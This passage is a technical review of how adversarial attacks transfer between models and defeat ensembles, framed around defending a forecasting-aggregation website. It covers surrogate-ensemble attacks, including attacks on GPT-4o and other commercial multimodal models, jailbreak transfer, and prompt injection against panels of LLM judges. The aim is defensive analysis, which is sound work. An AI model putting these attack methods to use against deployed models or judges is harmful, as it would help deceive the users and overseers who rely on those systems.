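| ViT-L-16 | 55.6% | 89.6% | 42.5% | 44.7% | 13.0% |
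| BiT-50x1 | 4.5% | 5.7% | 100.0% | 51.4% | 7.0% |
| BiT-101x3 | 8.6% | 13.7% | 75.9% | 100.0% | 7.8% |
| ResNet-56 | 6.6% | 5.3% | 22.5% | 11.8% | 85.9% |

Attacks built on BiT-50x1 fooled ViT-L-16 in 5.7% of cases, but attacks built on ViT-L-16 fooled BiT-50x1 in 42.5%. The same imbalance appeared on two other image datasets, CIFAR-100 (15.5% and 47.6%) and ImageNet (11.8% and 34.3%). An attacker who can download a transformer in this group would therefore threaten the BiT models far more than one who can download a BiT model would threaten the transformers.

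Transfer rates between models in the same family were often above 75%, and between the two ResNets they were above 80% in both directions. But there were many exceptions. On ImageNet, attacks transferred between the two BiT models only 25% to 28% of the time, while attacks built on ResNet-50 fooled the smaller BiT model 55% of the time. Attacks built on a hybrid of transformer and convolutional layers fooled BiT-50x1 61.0% of the time, more often than they fooled any of the pure transformers. Transfer also varied with image size. Attacks built on ViT-L-16 at its standard image size fooled a version that takes larger images 64.5% of the time, but only 43.4% worked in the other direction.

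The families also differ in more than architecture. BiT models are convolutional, like the ResNets, but attacks built on the pure transformers fooled BiT models 42.5% to 62% of the time on CIFAR-10, compared with 13% to 20% for the ResNets. One reason may be that the transformers and the BiT models were both pretrained on very large image collections. The experiment cannot separate this from other differences, such as size and accuracy.

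Suppose ViT-L-16, BiT-101x3 and ResNet-56 are combined by majority vote, and an attack always fools the model it was built on. The correct label then loses its majority whenever the attack also fools at least one of the other two models. Based on the table, this would happen on about 45% to 58% of images for an attack built on ViT-L-16, 14% to 22% for one built on BiT-101x3, and 12% to 17% for one built on ResNet-56. The low end of each range assumes that the other two models' failures overlap as much as possible, and the high end assumes that they never overlap. All of these rates would be much lower than the 100% for a single model that the attack always fools.

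Pairwise transfer rates describe only attacks aimed at one model, so they can overstate how well a combination resists an attacker who knows all its members. Mahmood and colleagues illustrate the problem with a similar calculation. They pair the large-image version of ViT-L-16 with BiT-152x4 and pick one of the two at random to classify each ImageNet image. An attack built on the transformer fools it every time and fools the BiT model 26.3% of the time, so it should succeed in (100% + 26.3%)/2 = 63.15% of cases. By this calculation, the combination would get 36.85% of the attacked images right, while the transformer alone gets none. But an attacker who knows both models can look for an image that fools both, and Mahmood and colleagues go on to build such an attack. The same objection applies to the majority vote.

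### Attacks on inputs and attacks on internal representations

The image classifiers of 2021 differ greatly from the language models on the website, but newer research covers attack transfer more generally. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) argue that whether an attack transfers depends on where the attacker makes the change. Attacks on the input, such as altered pixels or words, can transfer, but attacks on a model's internal representation (the list of numbers it computes from the input partway through) generally transfer only if the two models arrange those numbers in nearly the same way.

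Their proof uses two networks that compute exactly the same function. The first turns an input x into a representation φ(x) and multiplies it by weights w, so that f(x) = w·φ(x). The second holds the same information in different coordinates, Q⁻¹φ(x), and uses the weights Qᵀw. Q cancels, so the two outputs always agree and any altered input harms both equally. But if the attacker adds the same change δ directly to each representation, the first output moves by w·δ and the second by w·(Qδ). When Q is a random rotation, the second output is as likely to move against the attacker's intended direction as with it. For the strongest attack of a given size, the second output moves on average about √(2/(πH)) times as far as the first, where H is the number of dimensions in the representation. With 3,072 dimensions, that is 1.4% as far.

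The half of the proof about inputs is less informative for a defender. If two networks have identical outputs, an altered input that fools one also fools the other. Different models agree on most ordinary inputs, but they may well respond differently to adversarial examples, which are unusual inputs, and the proof doesn't establish how often they do.

Gupta and colleagues trained ten ResNet18 classifiers that differed only in their random starting values. Attacks on the pixels fooled unseen copies about as often as the copies they were built on, or slightly less often. Attacks on the internal layers worked just as well on the copies they were built on but much less well on unseen copies, though attacks on the first layer transferred somewhat. Allowing larger changes made these attacks stronger on their source but did not help them transfer, and building them on up to seven copies at once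 did not help either.

For language models, the researchers fed in learned vectors in place of words. These vectors almost never worked on a model from another developer, but they worked across 13 versions of one 3-billion-parameter Llama model, which the researchers had made by further training on three different datasets. The internal representations of any two of these versions had an average cosine similarity above 0.9, where 1 means that the vectors point the same way. For independently developed models, it was below 0.05. A second similarity measure, CKA, separated the two groups less clearly, with values above 0.99 for the related versions and from about 0.4 to 0.99 for unrelated models. Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its developer's restrictions, follow a similar pattern. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and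 He, 2025) found that strong jailbreaks transfer more reliably between models with similar representations.

The website should therefore check which base models its members come from, since two services adapted from the same open model would probably share many weaknesses. The failure of internal attacks to transfer offers little other reassurance, because the trader can't insert vectors into a model that someone else runs. She can only supply words and numbers, and attacks that use those can transfer. Gupta and colleagues also cite research suggesting that internal representations become more alike as models grow. If so, even large models from unrelated developers could become easier to attack together.

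### Electricity, prices and other time series

The first transfer tests on forecasting models involved electricity demand. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks* (2019), the attacker cannot see or query the forecasting model and has only historical data with the same kinds of inputs. She trains a surrogate model on these data, and the false temperatures that cause errors in the surrogate also make the real model's forecasts very inaccurate. A companion paper, *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks* (2019), reports the same result for electricity demand in Switzerland. Neither paper explains why the attack transfers.

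*Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning for Multivariate Time Series Regression* (Mode and Hoque, 2020) compared a convolutional network with two recurrent ones, an LSTM and a GRU, which process a series step by step and retain information from earlier steps. On household electricity data, the stronger of two direct attacks raised the forecast error by 25.9% for the convolutional network, 22.9% for the LSTM and 21.7% for the GRU. Attacks also transferred between architectures, most effectively when they were built on the convolutional network. On Google's share price, attacks built on that network raised the GRU's error by 23.4%. The LSTM and GRU are similar, so this study covers a narrower range of architectures than the image study.

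Similar results exist for models that classify time series. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification* (2019) describes attacks built on a ResNet and tested on a different convolutional network trained on the same data. The second network's accuracy fell by 38.2% under the fast gradient sign method and by 42.8% under the basic iterative method.

*Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* (2022) reports an attack that did not transfer from DeepAR, which forecasts each series separately, to DeepVAR, which forecasts many series together. The attacker tried to distort the forecast for one series by altering only the others. DeepAR's gradient was of little use for this because DeepAR does not model how one series affects another. The difference in architecture protected DeepVAR here, but an attacker who built the attack on a model that forecasts the series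 jointly would not have this problem.

Su and colleagues tested four recent forecasting models on three datasets, using each model as a surrogate for attacking the other three. Their attack also gives each reading a single false value, as a real attacker would have to. A forecaster uses a moving window of past values, so Monday's reading is part of Monday's forecast, Tuesday's and many later ones. Earlier methods computed a separate change for each window and could require Monday's reading to be higher in one forecast and lower in the next. Su and colleagues instead add up the gradients from all the windows that contain a reading and use the sum to choose one change for it.

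The attack did more damage to unseen models than older methods did, whether those methods were under the same restriction or free to use contradictory values. This may be because a change that has to work in many windows depends less on how one model responds to one window. The result is a problem for a combination whose members use histories of different lengths, because a single false reading can be designed to affect all of them.

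### Large pretrained forecasters

Zhang and colleagues attacked six pretrained forecasting models and found that the damage varied widely. The table shows the error each attack added, as a multiple of the model's normal error, averaged over sixteen combinations of attack size and share of time steps altered. The gradient attack is white-box and the query attack is black-box.

| Model | Electricity, gradient attack | Electricity, query attack | Solar power, gradient attack | Solar power, query attack |
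|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 27.25 | 1.45 | 48.79 | 3.03 |
| TimeMoE | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.65 | 1.43 |
| UniTS | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| Moirai | 0.31 | 0.06 | 1.05 | 0.72 |
| Chronos | not practical | 0.05 | not practical | 0.63 |
| TabPFN-TS | not practical | 0.53 | not practical | 1.64 |

TimesFM was by far the easiest model to damage, but it was also among the most accurate without an attack, so weights based on past accuracy would tend to favour it. The gradient attack raised its error on the electricity data from about 27% of demand to roughly 7.6 times demand. In a plain average of five forecasters, TimesFM alone could add an error of about 1.5 times demand.

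Some models may only appear to resist gradient attacks. TimeMoE sends each input to a few specialised parts of the network, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this routing disrupts the gradient. The query attack is normally weaker than the gradient attack, but it did about twice as much damage to TimeMoE. This suggests that the model has weaknesses that its own gradient doesn't reveal, and an attack built on another model might exploit them. Chronos and TabPFN-TS convert numbers into categories, which makes the standard gradient attack impractical but leaves them open to query attacks and, in principle, to attacks transferred from other models.

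Zhang and colleagues did not test whether an alteration built on one of the six models worked on the others. In all the models they examined using gradients, the most recent readings had the most influence on the attack. An attacker who knows nothing about a forecaster's architecture can therefore make a good guess about when to tamper, but still has to know which way to change each reading, which may differ between models.

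### Weather forecasts

Studies of AI weather models have mostly tested each attack on the model it was built for. *Forecasting Fails* (2025) reports that such models are highly vulnerable to small changes in the starting weather data. Deng, Galib and colleagues (2025) show in *FABLE* how an attacker could change the forecast for chosen places while leaving it nearly the same elsewhere. They assume white-box access because the developers of GraphCast, GenCast, FourCastNet, Aurora and Prithvi-WxC have published their models, and they leave black-box attacks to later work. Combining these five would mix models from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, Microsoft, and IBM and NASA, but an attacker could study all of them and would not need an attack on one to work on the others.

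Imgrund and colleagues measured their attack on GenCast by the median of five forecasts, all from the same model with different random noise. The attack moved the median far enough to produce false hurricanes, but this did not test a combination of different models. The researchers suggest that an attacker without access to a model could train a surrogate on its published forecasts. They did not try this, and they expect it to be slow because the attacker cannot choose the weather data the model receives.

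In *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models*, Deng, Santos and colleagues (2025) attack GraphCast so that its forecasts show a cyclone on a false path. The program that finds cyclones in those forecasts follows fixed rules and has no usable gradient, so they train a neural network as a surrogate for it. The attack developed with the surrogate also works on the real program, but this result doesn't show whether an attack on one weather model would work on another.

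The same paper mentions a simpler kind of tampering. French authorities investigated suspected interference with temperature sensors at Charles de Gaulle airport in Paris after unusual spikes coincided with profitable bets on the prediction market Polymarket. Someone can warm a sensor without knowing anything about the forecasting models. Every forecaster that uses the reading receives the same false temperature, and a good forecaster should respond to it.

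None of these experiments on numerical forecasters combined different architectures and measured how far an attack on one member moved the combined forecast. The image experiments counted wrong labels, so they don't show how far a number would move. This would be fairly easy to measure with the models that Zhang and colleagues used. A researcher could design an altered series to attack TimesFM, give the same series to the other five models, and record how far and in which direction each of the six forecasts moved. The shifts in the mean and median of the six would then show how much the attack affected the combined forecast.

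## When the attacker targets the whole combination

An attacker who knows every member doesn't have to build an attack on one model and hope that it transfers. She can search for a single altered input that works on all of them, by replacing the loss of one model with a weighted sum of losses:

w₁·L(f₁(x + δ), y*) + … + wₙ·L(fₙ(x + δ), y*)

Here y* is the forecast she wants, and L measures how far a member's forecast is from it. She looks for the change δ that makes the sum smallest, and her weights set how much each member counts. She could instead average the members' outputs and attack the average, but *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2022) reports better results from weighting the losses.

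The two simple electricity models show how much a difference between members limits the attacker. If she could alter each model's inputs separately, she could raise A's prediction by 1.0 and B's by 0.8, and so their mean by 0.9. But both models receive the same inputs, so she can raise the mean by at most 0.7, by lowering the third input, on which they disagree, by a full unit. The disagreement reduces the damage by 0.2, which is less than a quarter.

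Her best attack also depends on the combination rule. If she needs both forecasts to rise as much as possible, she should lower the third input by only 0.6 units, which raises each forecast by 0.68. If the rule takes the median of five forecasts, she needs to raise only three, so she can ignore the two that are hardest to move.

An attack can make the sum small without fooling every member, because a large success on one can offset a failure on another. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016), an early work on attacking several models at once, reports that some of its altered images failed to fool models that the attack had used.

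### A blended attack on two image classifiers

Mahmood and colleagues built a joint attack on a vision transformer and a convolutional BiT model, the pair for which a simple calculation from transfer rates had promised some protection. At each step the attack blends the two gradients and moves every pixel a little in the direction of the blend's sign:

G = α₁ · φ ⊙ ∂L₁/∂x + α₂ · ∂L₂/∂x

The first term is for the transformer and the second is for the BiT model. The map φ records the transformer's attention to each part of the image, and ⊙ multiplies it by the gradient pixel by pixel. The weights α₁ and α₂ mattered a great deal. The table shows how many images each model still classified correctly after the attack, out of 1,000 it had classified correctly before.

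| Dataset | Weight on transformer | Transformer correct | BiT correct | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 94.9% | 0.1% | 47.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.9998 | 27.3% | 24.7% | 26.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.5 | 3.7% | 48.9% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.9985 | 16.7% | 14.5% | 15.6% |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 56.7% | 0.2% | 28.5% |
| ImageNet | 0.99 | 13.3% | 12.0% | 12.7% |

With equal weights on CIFAR-10, the attack fooled the BiT model almost every time and the transformer hardly ever. It worked against both only when nearly all the weight went to the transformer. The right weights are hard to guess. On CIFAR-100, equal weights fooled the transformer but fooled BiT only about half the time, yet the attack worked better with even less weight on BiT.

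Mahmood and colleagues report attack success rates of 74.0% on CIFAR-10, 84.4% on CIFAR-100 and 91.8% on ImageNet, although their detailed ImageNet results imply 87.3%. These rates are averages over the two models, because the defense picks one at random to answer. The share of images that fooled both models can't be higher than the average. Based on the table, it was between 48% and 73% on CIFAR-10 and between 75% and 87% on ImageNet.

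On CIFAR-10, the joint attack did only slightly better than a much simpler attack on the transformer alone. The simpler attack fooled the transformer about 94% of the time and the BiT model about 45% of the time, so it would fool a defense that picks between the two models at random roughly 69% of the time. On ImageNet, the same calculation gave 63%, and the joint attack improved on that by much more. On both datasets, the second model family added little protection against an attacker with full access to both models.

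### The same pair against an attacker without access

Mahmood and colleagues then tested attacks without access to the models' internals, and the pair did much better. The first of these black-box attacks, RayS, uses only the label that the defense returns. With up to 10,000 queries per image, it tries many directions in which to alter the image, measures how large a change in each direction is needed to change the label, and keeps the direction that needs the smallest change. Under this attack, the pair's accuracy was higher than a single model's by 66.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 73 on CIFAR-100 and 32.1 on ImageNet.

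The mixture of architectures does not seem to explain the whole gain. Under RayS on CIFAR-10, the transformer alone kept 14.5% accuracy and the BiT model alone kept 3.7%, while a random choice between them was right at least 66.5% of the time. If RayS had reliably fooled one model and never the other, the random choice would have been right only half the time. On many images, then, RayS must have failed to fool either model reliably.

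The likely reason is that the defense chooses a member separately for each query. RayS has to find where the label changes, and near that point the same image may get one label from the transformer and another from the BiT model, so the search follows contradictory answers. This requires the two models to differ, but random noise can cause the same confusion in a single model. *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) adds noise to every query that one model receives, and shows that the protection depends on how large this noise is compared with the small changes the attacker makes to test directions. *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Nguyen, Lao and colleagues, 2023) adds the noise to a model's internal layers, with little loss of accuracy, and this defense also resists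 attacks that see only labels.

Two more tests would separate the explanations, one of the same pair under a fixed rule such as an average and one of the transformer alone with noise. Mahmood and colleagues used random selection in all their combinations, so we can't tell from their main results how much of the gain against RayS would remain if a website published an average instead.

Their second black-box attack gives better evidence for mixing families. It trains a surrogate on the labels that the defense gives to the full training set. Randomness should interfere much less here, because both members classify ordinary images correctly about 98% of the time and so give the surrogate nearly the same labels. The pair kept 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10, 26.2 points more than a single model.

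That attacker had only one surrogate, a transformer, to use against a transformer and a convolutional network. The choice of surrogate can change the result greatly. With a tenth of the training data, attacks built on a transformer surrogate without pretraining left the ViT-L-16 transformer 92.4% accurate, while attacks built on the same surrogate pretrained on a large image collection cut this to 53.0%. Acharya, Barnett and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems*, found something similar with classifiers that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. One transformer kept at least 94.6% accuracy against six attacks built on a VGG11 surrogate, with changes too small to notice. Three query attacks of comparable visibility cut its accuracy to about half, and models that resisted attacks aimed at them still misread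 ballots altered to fool other models. A good result against one surrogate is therefore weak evidence of protection against an attacker who has several.

### Choosing members at random

Much of the research on combinations that pick one member at random is discouraging. In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) prove that the usual white-box tests can overestimate the robustness of these combinations. Using an attack designed for them, they found the combinations more vulnerable than a single model trained on adversarial examples. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) works out the conditions under which random selection can help.

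Random selection doesn't hinder the trader if she prepares her attack elsewhere. An input that raises the five members' predictions by 0.22 on average also raises a randomly chosen member's prediction by 0.22 on average. The website's figure would only become more erratic and lose the accuracy that comes from averaging.

Drawing the combination's members from a larger pool that the attacker does not fully know is more promising. *Breaking Transferability of Adversarial Samples with Randomness* (2018) reports that an attacker who holds every member of a fixed combination defeats it completely. When the defender drew ten networks at random from a larger pool, the weakest version of the attack failed. *What's in the box?!* (2021) finds that the attack's success depends on how many of the defender's models the attacker holds. An attacker who held all four models of a set reduced accuracy to nearly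 zero on each of them. A website that rents its models from well-known companies can keep its selection secret, but the pool of candidates is small and public.

Random selection looks better when the members are defended. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (Rathbun, Mahmood and colleagues, 2022) first tested attacks designed for one defense on others, and on average only 21.62% carried over. The paper then set up a game in which the attacker chooses among attacks, including joint ones, and the defender chooses how often to use each defense or group of defenses. The best mixture raised robustness on CIFAR-10 by 37.3% over the best single defense tested. That mixture is optimal only against the attacks included in the game, so a new joint attack could reduce the gain.

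### More surrogates, more transfer

An attacker without access to the members can still use the joint method, by applying it to a large collection of models she does own. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, measured what each additional surrogate is worth. They used up to 64 public image classifiers to make pictures look like a chosen object, such as a cat or a ship, to seven classifiers outside the collection. The success rate on an unseen model followed

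success = α · log T + C

where T is the number of surrogates, and α and C depend on the target model and the chosen object. Each doubling adds the same amount, so going from 32 surrogates to 64 gains as much as going from one to two. The rule has to flatten somewhere below 100%, and with few surrogates the results varied a lot with which ones were drawn.

Simply averaging many gradients does not produce this growth. Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of ordinary classifiers point in nearly unrelated directions, so their average shrinks as models are added and the search stalls. With 64 unrelated gradients of equal length, the average is only an eighth as long as each one. The common weakness attack addresses this by favouring changes for which the models' gradients agree, in regions where the loss is flat. SVRE reduces the variation between gradients from step to step. The logarithmic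 growth appeared only with methods of this kind.

Mixing architectures makes the conflict worse, which should help a defender, but attackers have found ways around that too. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* (2025) observes that convolutional networks tend to rely on the parts of an image that transformers ignore. Its attack merges the gradients from both kinds of region and beat two leading joint attacks by 15.0% and 9.6% on average.

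An attack can work even when no surrogate shares the target's architecture. In *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attacked an unseen vision transformer using only convolutional networks. The attack succeeded 54.7% of the time with four networks and 85.5% with twenty. In Mahmood and colleagues' tests, which allowed pixel changes of about the same size, single ResNets fooled a similar transformer about a quarter of the time. Yang and colleagues also ran the attack with a new set of four of the twenty networks at each step. This took about a fifth as much computation as using all twenty and still succeeded 77.3% of the time. Gains slowed after about twenty surrogates.

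In their best-known result, Liu and colleagues report success rates above 90% against GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that reads images as well as text. They reached these rates for only some of the objects they tried, and only at the larger of two limits on how far each pixel could change.

| Object that GPT-4o should report | Smaller changes | Larger changes |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 58% | 99% |
| Bird | 56% | 97% |
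| Ship | 57% | 91% |
| Deer | 40% | 89% |
| Car | 22% | 52% |

The attack used 12 surrogates, not 64, and all were CLIP encoders, which turn images into lists of numbers that match their captions. These encoders seem to be a good guide to how commercial models process images. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) alters images to mislead shopping agents. Images made with one surrogate fooled GPT-4o 13% or 16% of the time, compared with 41% for two surrogates and 45% for four. The paper suggests that two surrogates captured most of what CLIP-based models have in common. Consistent with this, the attack fooled a standard CLIP encoder 82% of the time but InternViT, a different type of encoder, only 39%.

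A few queries to the target can replace many surrogates. Cai and colleagues craft an image against 20 equally weighted surrogates and submit it to the target. If it fails, they try both raising and lowering one surrogate's weight, submit the two new images, and keep the one that came closer. The search adjusts 20 weights rather than thousands of pixels, so it needed only about three queries per image to make unseen classifiers return a chosen label more than 90% of the time. The trader could do the same against any hosted member that accepts her queries, and use the published average to check her progress.

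### Why diverse surrogates help the attacker

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, explain in theory why a varied set of surrogates works. They imagine that surrogates and targets come from one large population of models, and define an attack's transfer error as the gap between the average loss it causes across that population and the largest average loss any allowed change could cause. For squared error, the gap splits into

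transfer error = best possible loss − vulnerability − diversity

Vulnerability is the loss of the population's average prediction. Diversity is the variance of the individual predictions around that average.

Suppose the correct output is 1, and an altered input makes two models answer −0.2 and −0.6. Their squared errors are 1.44 and 2.56, which average 2.00. Their average answer is −0.4, and its squared error of 1.96 plus the variance of the two answers, 0.04, also equals 2.00. For a given effect on the average answer, an attack therefore causes a larger average squared error in the individual models when their answers differ more.

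Combining forecasts works because, by the same identity, the squared error of an average equals the members' average squared error minus their variance. A website that publishes the mean therefore suffers only the vulnerability part of the damage, not the diversity part. This benefit may be small. Yao and colleagues trained 54 small networks on three image datasets, with six architectures, three ways of transforming the training images and three strengths of regularization, and attacked a separate ResNet-18. The variance was about a tenth of the loss, and as little as about a hundredth on CIFAR-10, so nearly all the damage moved the average.

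Variety helps the attacker in a second way, which the split does not capture. Yao and colleagues also prove an upper limit on transfer error that falls as the number of surrogates grows and as their parameters become less dependent on each other. An attacker learns more about which weaknesses are common by studying twenty unlike models than by studying twenty near-copies of one. Yang and colleagues found a modest effect in the same direction. Attacks built on four surrogates from a single convolutional family fooled the targets 65.6% to 76.5% of the time on average, depending on the family, compared with 78.5% for attacks built on one surrogate from each of the four families. Increasing the number of surrogates from four to twenty raised the success rate by about 20 percentage points.

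The theory assumes that the defender's models resemble the ones the attacker can collect. This assumption would fit less well if a model had an unusual design or private training data, or if developers had deliberately trained the models to have different weaknesses.

### Fooling one unseen model or most of them

The scaling results count success against one unseen model at a time. To move a median or win a vote, the attacker has to fool most of the members with the same input. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) tested an attack built on four convolutional networks against four transformer-based models it had not used. The attack fooled them 32.2%, 52.6%, 65.3% and 67.5% of the time, so it fooled all four at once on at most 32.2% of images. If the four failed independently, it would have fooled at least three of them on about 37% of images, but the figure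 could be as high as 73%, depending on how their failures overlapped.

Whether a majority vote helps depends on how often the attack fools each member. If an attack fools each of five members 30% of the time, independently, it fools three or more only 16% of the time. If it fools each of them 70% of the time, it fools three or more 84% of the time, so the combination does worse than a typical member.

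Recent attacks on commercial models that read images fall on both sides of this line. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) used five surrogates of three kinds and counted a success only under a strict similarity threshold. Its attack succeeded on GPT-4o 54.3% of the time, but only 17.7% to 30.7% of the time on five newer models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. If those five models failed independently at those rates, the attacker would win a vote among them about 11% of the time. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (October 2026) reported an average success rate of 66.7% on three GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. At that rate, again assuming independent failures, the attacker would win about 79% of votes. The two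 papers used different attacks and targets, so comparing them does not show that newer models are weaker. Neither set of rates shows how often one image fooled several models at once. The failures probably overlap, so both vote estimates are rough.

The attacker is more likely to succeed if her surrogates cover every kind of member she expects. *Ensemble-based Blackbox Attacks on Dense Prediction* (2023) tested whether one image could fool two unseen systems, a detector that draws boxes around objects and a segmentation model that labels every pixel. When the attack was tuned on surrogate detectors, it worked increasingly well on the detector but barely affected the segmentation model. Tuning it on surrogate segmentation models had the reverse effect. When the surrogates included both kinds, the attack became more successful on both targets. For a defender, an unusual member is most useful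 while the attacker has nothing similar to practise on.

### Joint attacks on language models

The website's five members read text, and there is less evidence on joint attacks against models that do. The closest experiments attack judges, which are language models that score other models' answers. *Turning Bias into Bugs* (2026) describes an attack that rewrites an answer's style until a judge scores it higher. Answers tuned to one judge seldom worked on another, because the judges reacted to different and sometimes opposite features. But almost all of them gave higher scores to longer answers and to answers with more italics. An attacker who faces one judge will exploit whatever works best on it, but one who faces a panel has reason to use the biases its members share instead. The low transfer rates therefore overstate how well a panel would resist her.

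*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) found that panels of models help against prompt injection, in which the text under review contains instructions to the judge. In preliminary experiments, panels from one model family reduced the attacks' success much less than mixed panels, which the paper attributes to correlated errors. Its theoretical result on panel accuracy assumes that members err independently and are right more than half the time. An attack on the whole panel undermines both conditions, because the attacker looks for inputs on which the members go wrong together.

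### Training against attacks from public models

If attackers mostly practise on public models, a defender can train against attacks built on the same models. *PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) trains a classifier on adversarial examples built from publicly available models and tests it against 24 public surrogates and 11 attack methods. On ImageNet the classifier kept 62% accuracy under the strongest of these attacks, compared with 36% for the best model trained against white-box attacks, as is usual. It lost almost no accuracy on ordinary images. The website could not retrain the models it rents, but it could train a member with downloadable parameters this way and keep the result private.

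The gain is likely to shrink if the attacker learns of the defense. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) compared surrogates with and without defenses. Undefended surrogates gave better attacks on undefended targets. Defended surrogates gave better attacks on defended targets on average, and much better ones with the strongest attack methods. The choice among three defended surrogates made little difference, so the attacker would not need a copy of the website's own defense. She would only need to know that the website had one to decide which kind of surrogate to train.

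## Training members to be vulnerable in different ways

Members with different architectures still share weaknesses that a joint attack can exploit, so several research groups have tried to remove these weaknesses through training. These methods protect less than first reported, and a short calculation shows part of the reason.

### How much unrelated gradients help

Suppose that n members each have a gradient of length G, and that any two of these gradients have a cosine of c. The cosine is 1 when two gradients point the same way, 0 when they are unrelated and negative when they partly oppose each other. The gradient of the average forecast is the average of the n gradients, and its squared length is

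(nG² + n(n − 1)cG²) / n² = G² · (1 + (n − 1)c) / n

A small change to the inputs, of total length ε, moves a forecast by at most ε times the length of its gradient. An attacker can therefore move a single member by εG, but she can move the average by at most

εG · √((1 + (n − 1)c) / n)

With four members and unrelated gradients, the square root is 1/2, so combining the members halves the attacker's effect. She can restore it by doubling the size of her change. The table shows the share of her effect on a single member that remains in other cases.

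| Members | c = 0 | c = 0.1 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| 20 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.72 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.32 | 0.71 |

Even a small cosine between members' gradients soon limits how much extra members can help. Each gradient has a part of length G√c that all members share and a part of its own, and averaging shrinks only the latter. Some of the shared part has to stay because it includes the members' response to real information. If five members had a cosine of −1/4, the lowest possible, their gradients would cancel completely, and the average forecast would no longer respond to small changes in the inputs, whether false or genuine.

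The median does slightly worse than the mean here. If five members with unrelated gradients start from the same forecast, an attacker who concentrates on three of them can move each by εG/√3. That moves the median by 0.58εG, compared with at most 0.45εG for the mean.

These limits hold only for small changes, because a network's gradient varies from one input to the next. Adam and Speciel (2020), in *Evaluating Ensemble Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks*, expect independently trained networks to have roughly unrelated gradients anyway, and Liu and colleagues found much the same in ordinary image classifiers. Yet in Ravikumar and colleagues' tests, attacks on one ResNet18 usually fooled a separately trained copy. One likely reason is that attacks are often much stronger than they need to be. If the cosine between two members' gradients is 0.1, a change along one member's gradient affects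 the other a tenth as much, which is enough to fool it if the attack is ten times stronger than necessary. An attacker who takes many small steps can also move towards inputs where the members' gradients are more alike.

### Spreading out the wrong answers

In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) train image classifiers to agree on the right class but disagree about the wrong ones. A change to an image that pushes one member from "dog" towards "cat" may then push another towards "ship", so the average of their predictions may still favour "dog".

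Their method trains all the members together. It adds up the members' usual training losses and subtracts a reward for diversity:

α · H(F) + β · log det(MᵀM)

F is the average of the members' predicted probabilities, and H is its entropy, which is higher when the probabilities are more evenly spread. Each column of M holds one member's probabilities for the wrong classes, rescaled to length 1. The determinant is 1 when no two members put any probability on the same wrong class, and 0 when two members spread their probability over the wrong classes in the same proportions. The weights α and β set how much each term counts.

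For example, an ensemble might have three members that classify a picture of a dog into one of ten classes. With α = 2, the value Pang and colleagues used, the formula's best solution is for each member to give "dog" a probability of about 0.59 and to put about 0.14 on each of three wrong classes that the other two members leave at zero. Averaging the members' predictions then gives each wrong class a probability of less than 0.05. Pang and colleagues prove that the entropy term is necessary. Without it, the best solution is for every member to give "dog" a probability of 1, which leaves no probability to spread over the wrong classes.

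The method cannot work on a yes-or-no question, such as whether a central bank will cut its rate. Such a question has only one wrong answer, so all the columns of M are identical and the determinant is always zero. To use the method, a forecaster would have to divide the question into more outcomes, such as different sizes of rate change, so that there are at least as many wrong outcomes as members.

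Diversity training looked effective in the original tests. Pang and colleagues combined three ResNet-20 networks, which are small convolutional classifiers, and attacked them on CIFAR-10 with projected gradient descent. When the attack could change each pixel by up to 1% of its range, the combination was 23.4% accurate after ordinary training and 48.4% accurate after diversity training. Diversity training also slightly reduced the combination's error on normal images, from 6.78% to 6.56%.

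In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) strengthened the attack on the released models step by step, keeping the same limit on how much each pixel could change.

| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| As in the original test | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| A different attack added | 5% |
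| The added attack repeated | 0% |

The original attack took ten steps, each a tenth of the permitted change, so it could only just cross the permitted range if every step went in the same direction. It stopped before it had found the most damaging change. Pang and colleagues had tried several attacks, but three were close variants with the same settings and so the same flaw. The attack that Tramèr and colleagues added starts with a heavily altered image that the model already gets wrong, then follows the boundary between right and wrong answers back towards the original image.

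In the published results, the combination was 31.0% accurate under one attack, compared with 27.8% for a combination trained directly on adversarial examples. This was a warning sign, because Tramèr and colleagues thought a change in the training loss alone was unlikely to do better than training on adversarial examples.

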